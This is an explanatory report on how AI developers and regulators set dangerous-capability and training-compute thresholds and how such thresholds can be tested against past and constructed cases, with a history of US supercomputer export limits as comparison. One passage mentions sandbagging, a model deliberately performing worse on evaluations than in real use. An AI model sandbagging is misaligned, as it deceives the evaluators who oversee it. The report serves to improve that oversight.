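# Testing dangerous-capability thresholds for AI on past and constructed cases

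## What a capability threshold is and how to test one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, fixed in advance, at which the model's developer must add stronger safeguards or examine the model more closely. Such abilities include breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help and guiding a person with little training through making a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer holds back its release, or at the highest levels its further development, until certain protections exist.

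Anthropic and OpenAI published the first sets of such rules in late 2023, and about a dozen companies now have them. The documents have many names, of which "safety framework" is the most general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, observed in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds had become the most common kind in these frameworks.

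A capability threshold is a guess about where danger begins. Other people can check the guess by applying the threshold to test cases whose right answer they can judge independently of it. A test case may be a past incident, a model that somebody has already evaluated, or a constructed scenario, which is invented but specifies an actor, a target, the steps and what the model contributes. A retrospective test uses past cases and only the information people had at the time. Testing is difficult because dangerous events are rare and because each new AI system shifts the standard of comparison for the next.

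### Who must have thresholds

The main promise to set thresholds is voluntary. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the signatories undertook to set out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The commitments allow them to define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

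Two laws have since built on the companies' documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises both. The EU AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A provider can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which obliges it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices relate to both laws.

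A developer that sets its capability threshold too high and then respects it has not broken its own framework, so a fine for breaking the framework does not correct the mistake.

### Wording, measurement and safeguards

A capability threshold has three parts: a type of user, the help the model gives them, and a baseline for comparison. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "novices", people with a basic technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Such help is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. OpenAI judges uplift against the tools available in 2021.

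Nobody can measure that directly without letting novices try to build a weapon. OpenAI therefore runs automated evaluations as a proxy. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. The biological evaluations cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can commission slower "deep dives", such as expert probing or laboratory studies. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

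The remaining part is the safeguards that the threshold triggers. At High, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and put defences against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't in itself ban release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates the capability threshold from a later judgement on whether the developer may train or deploy the model with safeguards added.

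Each part can fail while the others hold. The wording can be too vague or too lenient, or it can be removed. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. xAI's model Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The evaluations gave a clear result, but the final framework no longer had a threshold to compare it with.

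Measurement fails when the proxy does not match the threshold's wording. A model may answer every question about virus culture and still be useless to a beginner at a lab bench, or it may score badly because the testers did not draw out what it can do. Because testers can miss abilities in this way, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says its testers must overcome or allow for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on evaluations than in real conditions.

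OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a gap in its safeguards at the "Critical" level, which is reserved for threats with no ready precedent. The framework defines this level for every area it covers but specifies no safeguards, only an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified some. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, assesses the parts of the framework separately. It expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber, considers the evaluations mixed, and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The gap became a practical problem on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

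### Risk thresholds and screening criteria

Capability thresholds differ from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in ten thousand per plant-year. Koessler and colleagues, who give both examples, regard risk thresholds as the more principled tool because a capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine a decision on their own. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how capabilities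 could lead to harm, and use the result to help set the capability threshold.

They also observe that companies seem to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm is. Thresholds that ignore likelihood can be too strict, and testers can detect this only if they include harmless cases.

A screening criterion is applied earlier and takes less work. It determines which models, or which kinds of capability, get a full assessment. Some screens sort models by the computing power used to train them. OpenAI screens capabilities instead, and one becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning someone can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm. It must be measurable by evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death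 or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be net new, meaning the outcome could not be brought about at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor with the tools of around 2021. And it must be instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI's list includes biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it held that the risks do not fit the criteria and the framework's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list for further research, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the danger from outside. Those capabilities seem to fail the measurability criterion, though Stelling and colleagues complain that OpenAI does not explain why the excluded categories fail its criteria.

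The Frontier Model Forum proposes a similar screen with four features: heightened marginal risk compared with existing tools, severity and scale, credibility, and speed or irreversibility. It does not require that a risk be measurable, and its example of large-scale damage starts at tens of billions of dollars, a tenth of OpenAI's figure. A danger that would cause $50 billion in damage, or one that nobody yet knows how to measure, could therefore pass the Forum's screen and fail OpenAI's. It would then never be tested against a threshold, however well drafted. Test cases drawn only from the categories a company already tracks cannot expose that kind of error.

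### The test, step by step

A full test of a draft threshold could run as follows.

1. Freeze the wording, along with the cut-off scores, the baseline and the safeguards. Frameworks change, sometimes while a model is close to the line. In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the Critical cyber threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its own framework in September 2025 and added a new tier of capability levels the following April.

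2. Collect cases that should trigger the threshold and cases that should not. Near misses, events that could have led to severe harm and did not, belong in the collection. The harmless cases need to include close calls, because a threshold earns no credit for ignoring a spell-checker. Finding enough cases takes work: Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most organisations do not systematically list ways in which people might misuse their systems.

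3. Ask people who did not write the threshold to judge the right answer for each case, before anyone applies the draft. Authors are prone to define danger as whatever their wording happens to cover. The judges need a standard of their own, and a rough risk threshold will do: how likely was severe harm, and how severe?

4. Apply the draft using only the information of the time. If outsiders discovered a model's hacking ability in March, the testers may not use that discovery when they reconstruct a release decision from January.

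5. Count misses and false alarms separately. A miss is a case that should have triggered the threshold and did not. A false alarm is a case that triggered it and should not have.

6. Let at least two raters apply the wording independently, and measure how far they agree.

7. Record how late the trigger came.

8. Keep some cases back, unseen, for the revised draft.

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot show that the model is under it. It makes sense to count these designations as triggers, since they bring the safeguards into force, and to mark them as precautionary. A developer that designated every model this way would record no misses, and the overuse would show only in its false-alarm count.

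### A worked example

Suppose a team has drafted a cyber threshold and gathered 30 cases. Independent judges decide that 10 of them should trigger it and 20 should not. The team holds back a random half of each group and gives the other 15 cases to two raters.

Rater A finds that six cases cross the threshold. Four of them are among the five dangerous cases and two are harmless, so A has missed one in five and raised false alarms on two in ten. Rater B also finds six, but catches only three of the dangerous cases and raises three false alarms. Set side by side, their answers look like this:

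| | B: crosses | B: does not cross |
|---|---|---|
| A: crosses | 4 | 2 |
| A: does not cross | 2 | 7 |

The raters agree on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, but part of that is luck. Two people who each said "crosses" to 40% of cases at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. At 0.44, the outcome depends a good deal on who rates the case. The four disputed cases are useful for finding the phrase causing the disagreement, perhaps one like "reasonably hardened targets", which OpenAI uses in its High cyber threshold.

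The raters must record their answers before they talk to each other, because the test measures their initial disagreement. Stelling and colleagues, who scored companies' frameworks against a detailed rubric, had several researchers review every score and repeated the process until disagreements were minimal. That is a reasonable way to reach a final score, but in a threshold test it would erase the evidence.

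OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision, meaning most triggers are correct, and high recall, meaning few misses. Rater A's precision is 4 in 6 and recall is 4 in 5. The recall figure may carry over to real use, but the precision figure will not, because dangerous cases make up a far larger share of test sets than of real use. If A's error rates held for 5 dangerous models and 200 harmless ones, the threshold would produce 4 correct triggers and 40 false alarms, a precision of 9%.

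### How much a few cases can prove

The team now revises its draft and opens the locked cases. The new wording catches all five dangerous ones, but five cases are only weak evidence that it would catch others.

If the threshold's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n independent cases is (1 − m)^n. If it does catch them all, the 95% upper bound on m is the miss rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

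| Dangerous cases, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Although the threshold caught all five held-back cases, the team cannot rule out that it misses nearly half of all dangerous models. The team cannot count the first five cases, which the revised draft also catches, to lower that limit to the 26% that goes with ten cases, because it rewrote the draft with those five in view. Holding cases back leaves fewer for revising the draft, which is a drawback when there are so few, but without held-back cases the result would only measure how well the team can fit a text to known answers.

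The formula assumes that the cases are independent and representative of those the threshold will be used on. AI cases don't fit either assumption well. Successive models from one company share training methods and evaluators, so three of them may provide little more evidence than one. If the ten cases in the collection were five pairs, and both cases in a pair always gave the same result, the bound would go back up from 26% to 45%. The known incidents are also only those that somebody noticed and disclosed, and stealthy cases are probably harder to catch. The collection also can't include future models, which matter most.

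OpenAI's criteria make past cases scarcer by design. A risk qualifies for tracking only if it is net new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with older tools. The Critical level also requires a threat with no ready precedent. Testers should therefore expect to find almost no past cases of exactly these harms. They have to use near misses, older events that resemble part of the threat, and constructed scenarios, and then argue about how close the resemblance is. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that aviation regulators could base their risk thresholds on empirical data and well-understood failures, whereas AI has little historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways.

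The baseline also creates a problem of representativeness. OpenAI compares biological uplift with the tools of 2021 and AI self-improvement with its researchers' 2024 baseline. Dates like these keep the wording stable. The Forum describes the alternative of measuring how much risk a model adds to what is already available, and warns that this can produce "risk creep", since each release raises the baseline for the next. The right answer for a test case from 2023 can therefore depend on whether the baseline is fixed or moving, and the judges in step 3 need to know which applies. OpenAI keeps its capability baselines fixed but may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

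### How late the trigger comes

A threshold fails if it flags dangerous models only after their release, even if it flags every one. The delay between a model crossing the threshold and someone noticing is the detection lag. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this lag formally.

They place danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. A new model's true level, y_t, rises as the technology improves. Testers cannot see it. They see only the highest level at which some test has detected an ability, so their estimate is a floor. The tests around any level u have a detection rate r(u), which is high where evaluators have built many good tests and low where they have built few. For a threshold at y*, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing by the time the true level reaches y_t is

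exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

If the detection rate has a constant value k, this becomes exp(−k(y_t − y*)). The integral runs from the threshold y* to the model's true level y_t because only tests in that range can detect a crossing. Tests below the threshold cannot show that a model has crossed it, and the model will fail any test above its true level.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5, let danger rise by one unit per time step, and compare two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The better programme takes 0.5 steps on average to detect the crossing, and the weaker one takes 1.5. The weaker programme misses the crossing with a probability just under 0.1. (Rates of about 2 and 0.5 per unit fit these figures, since exp(−0.5 × 5) is about 0.08.) Bova and colleagues then cut the detection rate to 0.1 for every level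 above 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests. This barely affects the better programme, because it has usually detected the crossing between 5 and 6. The weaker programme's chance of missing the crossing rises to 0.4.

Its average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average includes only crossings that the testers eventually noticed, and the ones they used to notice late are now missed. Retrospective tests that report lag should therefore report the miss rate too. The placement of the threshold also matters. In the same model, testers under either programme miss more than 80% of crossings when the threshold is above the point where testing thins out.

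The numbers are illustrative, as Bova and colleagues say, and their model has no false alarms and puts every danger on one scale. The practical lesson holds despite these simplifications. Evaluators need hard tests just beyond the threshold, and a company whose tests stop at the threshold will learn late, or never, that a model has crossed it. For real cases, the judges can estimate when a model first had the ability, and the testers can count the months and releases between that date and the trigger.

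### Published tests so far

No developer or regulator is known to have published a full test of this kind, which would apply a draft framework to a set of past cases. This finding is tentative, and a company may well have run such a test privately.

In the nearest published work, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Raters who apply the frameworks will disagree over undefined terms like these.

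But a company scores well for having a commitment, whatever its quality. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that scores well for defining its thresholds clearly but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before deployment. Their method cannot detect this, and they write that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether protections work in practice. That seems right for safeguards, but testing a threshold's wording requires less. A few people with no stake in the draft can start looking for cases the threshold misses, using a dated copy of the text and a public record of what a model did.

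## Limits on computing power, from supercomputer exports to AI training

Regulators often screen AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests what the model can do. Decades earlier, the United States used a similar limit on computing power to decide which computers its companies could sell abroad. Officials revised the limit many times, researchers tested it against a list of military uses, and auditors criticised both. No AI threshold has a comparable record yet.

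### The first export limits

The US had restricted computer exports since the 1940s, mainly to keep the machines out of Soviet weapons programmes. Personal computers made that policy unworkable. The Commerce Department freed the first PCs for export in January 1985, when manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). The department kept the strictest rules for supercomputers. A 1984 agreement with Japan, the other main producer, covered about ten of the fastest machines by name.

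In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Any computer rated at or above it needed special safeguards. The rating is calculated from a machine's hardware specifications, regardless of its speed on real tasks. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete, because ordinary machines were improving as well as the fastest ones. In early 1993 a Silicon Graphics employee complained to President Clinton that the company's workstations exceeded the supercomputer limit.

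### How the Stanford study tested a limit

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Goodman and colleagues to find out whether any limit on supercomputer exports still made sense, and a Stanford University research centre published their report. The study starts from the premise that a limit makes sense only if some important military problems require a powerful computer, some hostile countries can use the results, and governments can control who gets the machines.

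To check the first condition, Goodman and colleagues listed military applications, asked the people who ran them to name the smallest machine that could do each job in a useful time, and looked up that machine's rating. A global weather model with a 120-kilometre grid ran on a workstation rated at about 200 MTOPS, but the 45-kilometre forecasts that help commanders plan air operations needed more than 10,000. The most detailed figures came from interviews, and the rest from Defense Department data on several hundred other applications.

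The study also estimates the most powerful computer that governments could no longer keep from a determined buyer. A room-sized computer is easy to trace if its maker installs and services it, but a small one is hard to trace if it sells in the thousands through resellers and customers can upgrade it themselves. The study assumes that about two years after a machine's launch, governments can no longer control who gets it.

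A workable export limit has to lie between the performance of the most powerful uncontrollable machine and the requirement of the least demanding application above it. A lower limit would forbid sales that the law cannot prevent, and a higher one would free machines that a dangerous application needs. In mid-1995 the most powerful uncontrollable machine performed at between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. One group of applications began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, so a gap remained. But Goodman and colleagues expected uncontrollable machines to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, the controls could no longer restrict the first group of applications within about two years, or the second soon afterwards.

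By then, export controls could no longer restrict the computing power needed for most applications on the list, including the design of a nuclear weapon that would explode. Many of the research applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, note that engineers used a 958-MTOPS Cray to design even the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter.

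The Stanford method also asks whether anyone can enforce the threshold, which a test on past cases can easily leave out. A draft threshold could sort every case correctly and still be useless because the dangerous technology is already freely available. In AI, the nearest equivalent of A is the ability of the best model whose weights anyone can download.

Both A and B were uncertain estimates. The requirements came from American engineers with plenty of hardware, and Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that scientists with weaker machines may find methods that need less computing power, which would lower B. If machines became uncontrollable after one year instead of two, limits of 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would start to go out of date in 1996. Goodman and colleagues recommend a fresh analysis at least once a year.

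### Eight limits in eleven years

The government raised the limit but did not keep to an annual schedule. The figures below are the general limit until 1994 and, from 1996, the limits for countries such as China and Russia. They come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from the audits discussed later.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Workstations, by early 1993 |
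| 1994 | 1,500 | Widely sold machines of 4,000–5,000, by 1995 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Ordinary machines, which the Stanford study expected to reach about 7,500 by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Clusters of about 70,000, reported two months earlier |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | The same clusters |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | The same clusters |
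| January 2001 | 85,000 | Servers of about 190,000, which officials expected in early 2002 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A new measure of performance replaced MTOPS in 2006 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold. By 2004 a new desktop computer typically ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a task over a network. Each computer can fall below the export limit while the group far exceeds it. *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), reports that a Commerce Department advisory committee had described clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS in May 1999. The next three limits therefore could not keep that much power from anyone able to build a cluster. The Stanford study considered clusters only briefly,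 and its forecast of 16,000 MTOPS for the end of the decade looks far too low once clusters are included.

Government agencies disagreed about how much clusters mattered. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software their operators had to do much of the scheduling by hand. In 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department saw clusters as proof that export controls no longer worked. The MTOPS rating could not resolve the disagreement because it measured only the hardware's theoretical performance and left out most of what determines performance on a task shared among machines.

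### What the auditors criticised

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the 1996 decision and found two flaws in the Stanford study behind it. One was that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Its criteria were also loose, putting the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO found that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers free of restrictions. That doesn't quite refute the study, which was mainly concerned with American machines leaking out through resellers. Nobody had measured this leakage, though 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

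The study also left out the assessment the departments had requested of what hostile countries could do with the computers. It described only American uses, because the government did not collect the necessary data on other countries. The government made no threat assessment of its own before raising the limits, and officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. After the change, the number of export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

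The Energy Department produced a threat study in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It found that the value of a computer to a nuclear programme depended heavily on test data. India and Pakistan, which had tested weapons that May, might now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, which had been of little use to them before. A limit based on a machine's rating does not account for such changes in what a user can do with it.

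From 1998, Congress required the President by law to justify each increase in the export limit by reporting whether foreign suppliers offered such machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. The reports concentrated on availability and assessed it badly. The December 2001 report named ten companies that it said would be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS in early 2002. When auditors contacted the companies for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it with a formal study of foreign availability.

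The limit therefore erred in both directions. It was below what clusters could do in 1999 and above what servers could do in 2002. Each time, the justification was weakest on military danger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made the same criticism of the increase to 85,000, as did GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) of the first limit under the new measure. Availability is easier to document than danger, and industry had a strong incentive to supply the figures.

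### The AI limits

Export officials rated a computer's speed. AI laws count a total: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. For a language model it is roughly

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, considers training compute a useful proxy for ability because it correlates with benchmark scores.

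The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning and making synthetic training data both count towards the total. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

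This fixed number represents a standard that moves as models improve, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. When the EU institutions agreed on the law in December 2023, the Commission explained that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the leading models at the time.

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act has a remedy for each. A provider above the line may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission rejects the argument the provider can ask again after six months. For models below the line, the Commission can designate a model itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

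- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for instance text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
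- the number of registered end users

In the US, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 adopted the 10^26 threshold later that year and counts operations used for fine-tuning and other later modifications. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

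### Nine models against two lines

A model should fall above the EU line if, by the Act's own definition, it matched the most advanced models when it appeared. The verdicts below are rough, based on benchmark results published around each release, and others could dispute several of them. Compute figures for the closed models are Epoch AI's estimates, from its database *Data on AI Models*. Those for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are calculated from the formula and published details. Most of these models came out before the EU duties began to apply in August 2025, so the table shows how each line would have classified them.

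| Model and release | Training operations | Matched the best? | EU line, 10^25 | US line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Caught | Missed |
| Inflection-2, November 2023 | about 10^25 | No | Caught needlessly | Rightly left out |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | about 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Caught | Missed |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly | Caught | Missed |
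| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 3–4 × 10^24 | Yes, in maths and coding | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | probably above 10^26 | Only on some tasks | Caught, perhaps needlessly | Caught, perhaps needlessly |
| QwQ-32B, March 2025 | about 3.5 × 10^24 | Only in maths and coding | Arguably missed | Arguably missed |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Caught | Caught |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | Yes | Caught | Unclear |

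Excluding GPT-4.5 and QwQ-32B, whose results are the most doubtful, the EU threshold covers five of the six remaining models at or near the frontier, while the US threshold covers only one for certain. But the US order was meant to address serious security risks, not to identify the leading model, and the results are different when judged by that standard.

Developers have publicly reported signs of danger for two of the nine models. Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution. If only those two should trigger, the EU line catches both but raises five false alarms, including GPT-4. The US line catches Grok 4, raises one false alarm over GPT-4.5 and may miss GPT-5. This second answer key is weak because it relies on developers' verdicts about their own products, and DeepSeek and Alibaba,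 which makes QwQ-32B, had apparently published no thresholds to compare their models with. Still, the same line looks good or wasteful depending on which question the judges answer. Somebody has to choose that question before the test, and the choice differs between the EU Act and the US order.

False alarms matter less for a compute threshold than for a rule that stops a release, because the threshold is a screening criterion. The developer of a harmless model above it has to complete paperwork and an evaluation. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the presumption does not trigger a check on models below the threshold.

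DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case that a training-compute threshold misses. DeepSeek started with a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, which took little compute by comparison. QwQ-32B is even smaller and was trained the same way. Reasoning models also do much of their computation after release, when they answer questions, and training compute does not include it.

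Moving the threshold would not eliminate the errors in the table. A single threshold sorts models correctly only if every model it should cover used more compute than every model it should not. DeepSeek-R1 used about a third as much compute as Inflection-2, so a threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek-R1 would also cover Inflection-2. It would also cover Llama 3 70B, an older and weaker model that Epoch AI places just under 10^25 FLOP.

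Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is clearly the more capable model. OpenAI had found more to gain from additional training in reasoning than from a larger initial run. Better algorithms also gradually lowered the minimum computing power needed for the military applications in the Stanford study. Changes of this kind can make any single measure of progress less reliable, including the perplexity scores on which OpenAI has proposed to base thresholds.

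Annex XIII lets the Commission designate a model like DeepSeek-R1 as posing systemic risk based on its benchmark results or number of users. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and the evidence for both criteria comes mostly after release.

### How many models cross each line

In December 2023, the Commission had two models in mind for the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI counted an average of roughly two new models a month above that threshold during 2024, and by June 2025 it had identified more than 30 in all. In 2025 it projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that any rule based on training compute must either cover a large number of models or raise its threshold over time.

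The 2024 count supports the first part of that conclusion for the EU line. The projection for 10^26 is harder to check because no public count for 2026 seems to exist. By the summer of 2025, only a few models, including Grok 4, had clearly crossed 10^26.

The crowding comes from growth in the largest training runs. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That is roughly fourfold growth per year, compared with a factor of about 2.4 per year for the export limit over its eight fastest years. The EU threshold is half of GPT-4's training compute and a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

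A law could instead set its threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computing power. This would probably keep the number of regulated models steadier. But a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous after a rival trains a bigger one, and under a relative threshold, later models of the same size would eventually no longer be covered. A relative threshold suits the EU's definition, which is itself relative, but not a law aimed at a fixed level of harm.

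### Who can move the line

The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations, and the criteria in Annex XIII, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. The AI Act provides for such changes and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Those two trends are mainly reasons to lower the threshold, since they let developers get the same capability from fewer operations, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it.

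The US executive order let the Secretary of Commerce redefine its reporting conditions without Congress. This allowed quick changes, but the system depended on one president's order. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

None of these rules appears to require an outside audit of each change, as US law did for the computer exports. Those audits didn't stop any increases, but they recorded which claims had evidence behind them and found the error in the prediction about servers within months.

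### Closed models and the next test

The comparison above becomes less reliable as developers disclose less. An outsider who doesn't know the number of parameters and tokens can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of their capacity in use, but companies often keep those figures secret too. Epoch AI therefore begins its search for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by looking for any that score at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest model known to exceed that threshold.

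Searching for models with high benchmark scores is a sensible way to find candidates but a poor basis for testing a compute threshold. The search would miss any model that used a great deal of compute but scored badly, which is the kind of false alarm the test is meant to find. Where compute is estimated partly from benchmark scores, some of the agreement between compute and ability results from the estimation method.

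No public estimates of training compute seem to exist for the leading closed models of 2026, including OpenAI's Astra. Without such estimates, outsiders cannot repeat the test on the models for which it matters most. The EU AI Act requires providers to document the compute they used and give that documentation to the EU AI Office on request, so the Office is better placed to repeat the test.

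## Biological weapons thresholds applied to released models

Unlike compute limits, biological capability thresholds depend on test results. Since May 2025, several developers have had to decide whether a model they were about to release had crossed such a threshold. Outsiders can compare this small set of decisions with the wording of the thresholds.

### The lower thresholds side by side

Developers usually set a lower biological threshold for help that a beginner could use to make a known weapon, and a higher one for help that would let experts make a new weapon. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety, the lower thresholds of six companies share one basic criterion, that the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources, though the details differ. The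 table below uses the Forum's list of May 2025 and, for Anthropic, also version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What the help must achieve | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 list | People with a basic science background, funding and up to a year | Significant assistance in obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
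| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None in the threshold itself |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
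| Google DeepMind, 2025 list | A low-resourced actor | Significant assistance with scientific protocols that substantially raises the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | None in the threshold itself |

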